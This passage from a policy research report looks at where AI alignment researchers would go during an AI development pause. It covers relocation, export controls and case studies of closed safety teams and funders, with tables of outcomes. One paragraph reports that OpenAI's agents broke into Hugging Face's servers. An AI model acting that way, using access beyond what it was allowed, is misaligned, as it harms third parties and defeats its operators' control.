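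That seems to be a large part of what happened, because the study found that Chinese researchers were increasingly choosing to stay in China from the start. Europe also lost ground (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*), so it was not gaining the people America failed to attract.

Returns to China have also increased. A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, cited by Times Higher Education, counted 31 scientists of Chinese origin moving back in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Those totals cover every scientific field, and the study ends before the recent cuts to American science. All of these sources describe researchers in general, and most AI researchers do capabilities or applied work. None of the sources shows alignment researchers moving to China in any number.

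### Moving without changing employer

AI researchers can move abroad by transferring within their company, an option that a Soviet physicist or a stem cell biologist did not have. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and researchers in California, Zurich and Paris, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Tokyo. If the United States paused alone, an alignment researcher could ask for a transfer. She would keep her colleagues, her shares and her access to the models, and the company's lawyers would handle her visa. C, the cost of moving in the stay-or-leave condition, would therefore be much lower for her than for someone who had to find a new employer abroad.

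A transfer abroad would be less useful to a capabilities researcher if the law restricted everything an American company did in any country, because an American lab could not escape the pause by training its next model in London. If the law applied only to data centres in the United States, the lab could move whole teams abroad, and some of them might hardly notice the pause.

Companies can also relocate. In 2025 the AI startup Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and took about 40 of its technical staff with it. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large data centres to leave behind. A frontier lab would find this much harder, because it depends on a very large number of chips, and a government serious about a pause would surely block their export.

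Remote work could let people help a foreign lab without leaving home, as Belrose predicted in 2023. It suits alignment researchers who study open-weight models, since they can collaborate with a group in Beijing or Montreal from anywhere, as American stem cell scientists did with colleagues abroad. Frontier capabilities work is harder to do remotely, because labs that fear theft are reluctant to let people connect to their best models from another country, and researchers who worked on frontier training from home would still be subject to the law where they lived.

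### Legal limits on working for a foreign lab

American export rules apply to people as well as goods. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they live in China and use no American equipment. Within days, American makers of chip equipment withdrew staff from a Chinese memory-chip plant. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that people might also need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence.

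That warning did not cover ordinary commercial AI, so an American could still in principle work on a chatbot in Beijing. A government that had paused its own labs would have a strong reason to extend the chip rule, and could forbid its citizens and residents to help train any model above a certain size abroad. It would have little power over foreign researchers who had already left the United States, and they are the people most likely to go to China.

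Researchers can legally take general knowledge with them, but not their employer's secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese technology companies. General knowledge is hard to separate from secrets when a researcher remembers how a frontier lab trains its models. An alignment researcher who has worked on safety training may know nearly as much about training methods as a capabilities researcher, and would face the same risk of prosecution.

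Researchers who moved to China might have trouble leaving again. In 2025 journalists reported that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some of its researchers and that the Chinese government had advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Even if she could leave freely, an American who spent two years at a Chinese lab might struggle to get another job involving secret work at home.

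### Whether they would want to go

Some people would refuse a job in China whatever it paid, while others would see it as a chance to go home. In 2025 two AI researchers, both named Yao Shunyu, left American labs. One left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. The other left Anthropic, partly because he objected to its statements about China, and joined Google DeepMind. Both worked mainly on capabilities. The second case shows that a researcher who objects to an American lab won't necessarily join a Chinese one.

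Alignment researchers have an additional reason to refuse. Many of them entered the field because they fear what advanced AI could do, and joining a lab that kept going while others had paused would add to the danger. The table assumes that the United States pauses while Britain and China do not, and compares the hypothetical alignment researcher from earlier with a hypothetical capabilities researcher. The alignment researcher values safety work at an extra $200,000 a year and would need $300,000 to make up for doing capabilities work. The capabilities researcher values frontier work at an extra $150,000 a year and safety work at an extra $50,000. Moving to London costs either of them $100,000 a year, and moving to Beijing costs $150,000.

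| Offer | Worth to the alignment researcher | Worth to the capabilities researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit at home, $200,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Software company at home, $550,000, less $50,000 for the move | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Alignment team at a London lab, $450,000 | $550,000 | $400,000 |
| Capabilities team in Beijing, $640,000 | $190,000 | $640,000 |

He goes to London and she goes to Beijing. He leaves the country but stays in the field, so a funder of alignment research should worry much less than if he had joined the software company. But if Britain joined the pause and the London lab stopped hiring, he would take the software job.

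Her decision depends a lot on her personal life. If she would give up another $150,000 a year to stay near her family, the Beijing job would be worth $490,000 to her, and she would join the software company instead. For a researcher born in Beijing, family might count in favour of the move. That would fit with the evidence that China has limited appeal to American biologists outside the Chinese diaspora, and that few foreigners have gone there to work on AI.

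An alignment researcher might also move to China to help prevent a disaster. If the most capable models were in Beijing, the researcher might think that was the best place to work, even at a much lower salary. But a Chinese lab would have to trust a foreigner with its models, and the American government would have to allow work that can make a model more useful to its owner by making it more obedient. Working together from a distance would be easier. American export rules already exempt published research, so a researcher in California could publish a test for deception and a Chinese lab could run it on its own models.

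## What happened when AI safety teams and funders closed

Several employers and funders of AI safety work have closed or cut staff, and most of the people whose next jobs are known stayed in the field. These closures are better evidence of what alignment researchers would do in a pause than what happened to Soviet physicists, because those affected had the skills and job offers of AI researchers. But they were few, and they were job hunting while the rest of the AI industry was growing.

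### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and preventing pandemics. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. CryptoRank, relaying a Reuters report, says at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each. It is not clear how many of the recipients were alignment researchers.

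The FTX Future Fund's team of five, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees who had already been paid set the money aside in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. If AI share prices fell during a pause, grantees would not face this risk, because nobody would have a claim on a donor's past gifts.

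Korbinian Kettnaker, who was studying the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had to drop out of his PhD when his FTX funding fell through. His situation was similar to that of the trainees in the NIH study, who had no other way to stay in their labs when a grant arrived late.

Anthropic was much luckier because the $500 million it had received from FTX was an investment. The bankruptcy estate recovered its money by selling the shares to other investors, so Anthropic kept the cash and went on hiring.

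Within about a week, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it promised quick answers to urgent requests and replies to most others within six weeks. Applicants could reuse their Future Fund proposals, but Open Philanthropy warned that it was raising its standards and might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. Other people in the field set up a small emergency fund and a job-matching service.

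Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change career or find new work. That would pay fewer than four people for a year at the $200,000 nonprofit salary used in this report, so it must have gone to few people or covered short periods. Open Philanthropy made separate grants to organisations that had lost money.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. It spent the next few weeks ranking nearly all the grants it had made in this area over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, to work out how many it could still afford. Karnofsky estimated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023) that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's past grants, by value, would meet the new standard. He expected more organisations than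 usual to lose their funding, though with time to plan for it.

Yet total funding grew. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million the year before, although its available assets had lost almost half their value. The following year it gave more than $750 million.

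This is encouraging evidence about how donors might behave in a pause. Donors whose wealth falls can maintain their giving by giving away a larger share of what remains. A fund that gives away 4% of $10 billion pays out $400 million, and if its assets halve, it can pay out the same amount by giving 8%. The calculation earlier in this report assumed that donors give away a fixed share each year, in which case giving would have fallen by nearly half. Open Philanthropy could raise its share because its main donors planned to give away nearly all their money in their lifetimes and had so far spent it slowly. A donor already spending quickly would have less room to do so.

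The Future Fund's collapse is fairly good evidence of what happens to funding after a shock, but it shows very little about where people go. Nobody seems to have tracked the fund's grantees as Ganguli tracked Soros's grantees.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It did some of the earliest academic research on AI safety and governance. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

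The number of people still employed when the institute closed is not public, but it was probably small. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that by June 2022 the institute had already shrunk to its 2017 size. Lewis Hammond, one of those who remained, heard about the closure from a university IT worker who had come to take back Hammond's computer.

The institute did not run out of money. It never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2018, partly because of the hiring freeze. A donor who wanted to keep the staff in work would have had to find them another employer, much as a donor would have to do for researchers on work visas during a pause.

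The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. It left while it still had funding and before the faculty's restrictions had weakened it. In 2025 the centre had 40 full-time staff, as many as the whole institute had at its peak.

The rest of the institute also considered leaving. Senior staff discussed becoming independent, joining an Oxford college or moving to the physics faculty. Ough writes that they were reluctant to leave the university because they valued their association with it. That association was part of V in the stay-or-leave condition, and it kept people at an institute that could no longer hire. Some alignment researchers might similarly stay too long at a famous lab that was cutting back its safety work.

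The institute's five best-known researchers all continued in related work, though some had left before it closed. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a startup that is trying to build safe AI. Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, to work on AI governance. Anders Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new research centre in Sweden, and Bostrom went to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small nonprofit. Eric Drexler still works on AI governance and strategy, though Ough does not name an employer.

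Less is known about the junior researchers, most of whom left during the hiring freeze. Sandberg says they have "gone on to great things", and according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, its alumni will keep researching the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere. Both accounts come from people clearly fond of the institute, and neither includes the number of alumni who went into other work.

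### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* says the remaining members reportedly joined other research groups at the company.

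Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" for months, Lawfare reports. Its members still had their salaries and shares, so P had not changed, but they had lost computing power they needed to do the work well, which reduced V. A lab's safety team might face a similar situation in a pause if the lab kept paying its researchers but used its chips to earn money instead.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024, shrinking the group from about 30 people to about 16. Those who left shared a grievance about how OpenAI treated safety, so many of them might have gone even if their colleagues had stayed. The departures may therefore not have been a chain like the one in the example of six researchers at a nonprofit, although they look similar.

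Leike went to Anthropic. So did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who left in August and said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked with him on governance, joined the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that builds AI models and products. Schulman also moved there in February 2025, after about six months at Anthropic.

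Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the three best-known closed organisations in this section, and he stayed in the field after the first two. He had been an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute and was on the Future Fund's team when it collapsed. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024), though he disputes that account. He then started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

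OpenAI closed two more teams after Superalignment. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 to do policy research at a nonprofit. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was moving his staff to its other teams.

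Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work, but could not say where in the company they now worked.

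As far as the reports show, nobody on these two teams lost their salary because of the closures. But a safety researcher who moves to a product team has left safety work, just like one who joins a bank, and the move is harder to notice. If labs responded to a pause by reassigning researchers, employment figures might stay high even as alignment research fell sharply.

### Government cuts and the departures of 2026

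The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025 journalists reported that the Trump administration planned to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's recently hired staff, which would have hit the new institute hard. The first round of dismissals affected about 70 people across NIST, but it is unclear how many of them worked on AI safety. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left and later joined Anthropic to work on beneficial uses of its models.

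In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, a week before OpenAI publicly defended its decision. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that all three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that July.

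OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to examine the incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

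These reports do not mention any new jobs, which is unsurprising so soon after the dismissals. The three are likely to have good options, since Korbak used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. But their case is a poor guide to how researchers laid off in a pause would fare, because a lab could be more hesitant to hire someone whose last employer accused them of mishandling secrets, even if the accusation was unfair.

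Some researchers left labs in 2026 by choice. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to people in distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January. In February, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month and said he hoped to study poetry. These are a few of the year's departures, and they attracted attention partly because the people were senior.

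### Where they went

The table counts each person once, by the first job they are known to have taken after leaving. It groups universities with nonprofits, and counts companies founded to build safe AI as safety teams at other labs. People who took a job in another country appear under "abroad", whatever the work. The last column covers only people who can be counted individually.

| Event | Another lab's safety team | Nonprofit or government safety work | Capabilities or product work | Abroad | Out of the field | Unknown |
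|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund grantees, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, closed 2024 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Departures from OpenAI, 2024 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's mission alignment team, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Dismissals by OpenAI, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Resignations from labs, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
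| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Of the 15 people with a known destination, 12 (80%) stayed in safety or closely related work, including Sandberg in Sweden. MATS reports about the same share for its alumni. If all 14 people in the last column left the field, the share who stayed would be 41%, and if they all stayed, it would be 90%.

A few entries could be classified differently. Safe Superintelligence intends to build extremely capable AI as well as make it safe, so Sutskever might belong under capabilities work. Schulman would also belong there if the table used people's latest jobs instead of their first. With both changes, 10 of the 15 (67%) would count as having stayed. Sharma is listed as unknown because he had announced a plan but no new job.

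The true range is even wider, because the table leaves out everyone who cannot be counted, including most of the Future Fund's grantees, the Future of Humanity Institute's junior staff and the Superalignment members whom OpenAI moved to other groups.

### Why a pause could turn out differently

Well-known people are much easier to trace, because newspapers report it when someone like Leike changes jobs but not when a junior engineer leaves a safety team for an insurance company. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, about 14 people who worked on long-term risks had left OpenAI by August 2024, and the table names only about half that many from the period. Well-known people also get more offers, so the people missing from the table probably found it harder to stay in the field.

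Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 did so because they cared a great deal about safety (they had a high V) and so objected to the company's conduct. A lab that cut its safety budget during a pause would also displace less committed people, such as some recent recruits.

Safety jobs were also plentiful. The field doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, adding roughly 300 technical posts. That was several times the number of people who left OpenAI's safety teams and the Future of Humanity Institute combined.

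Rival labs were competing hard for staff throughout. In January, Fortune (2026) described large share packages from Google and Meta that researchers could sometimes turn into cash within months. A former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that some staff were leaving Thinking Machines because of "insane packages to return to OpenAI". These offers were mostly for people who build models, but when labs are this short of talent, a respected alignment researcher can usually find a lab that will let them continue their work.

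Labs' safety teams were the most common destination, and a pause that covered every lab could remove that option. Four of the 12 people who stayed in the field (Leike, Schulman, Vallone and Scandinaro) joined an established rival. If no lab had been hiring and all four had left the field, only eight of the 15 would have stayed, or 53%. Sutskever and Armstrong started companies, which needed investors. If they had found none and left the field too, the share would have been 40%. Some of these six would surely have gone to nonprofits instead, so these figures are pessimistic.

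A coordinated slowdown would not necessarily have this effect, since labs might expand their safety teams, as Anthropic did during its delay. Displaced researchers would lose the option of moving into safety work only if the labs lost so much income that they cut their safety budgets at about the same time.

If OpenAI paused alone and its safety team shrank, most of the team's senior members could probably find similar work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind within a few months. The events of 2024 are a reasonable guide to this case, since one lab had made itself less attractive to alignment researchers while its rivals were still growing.
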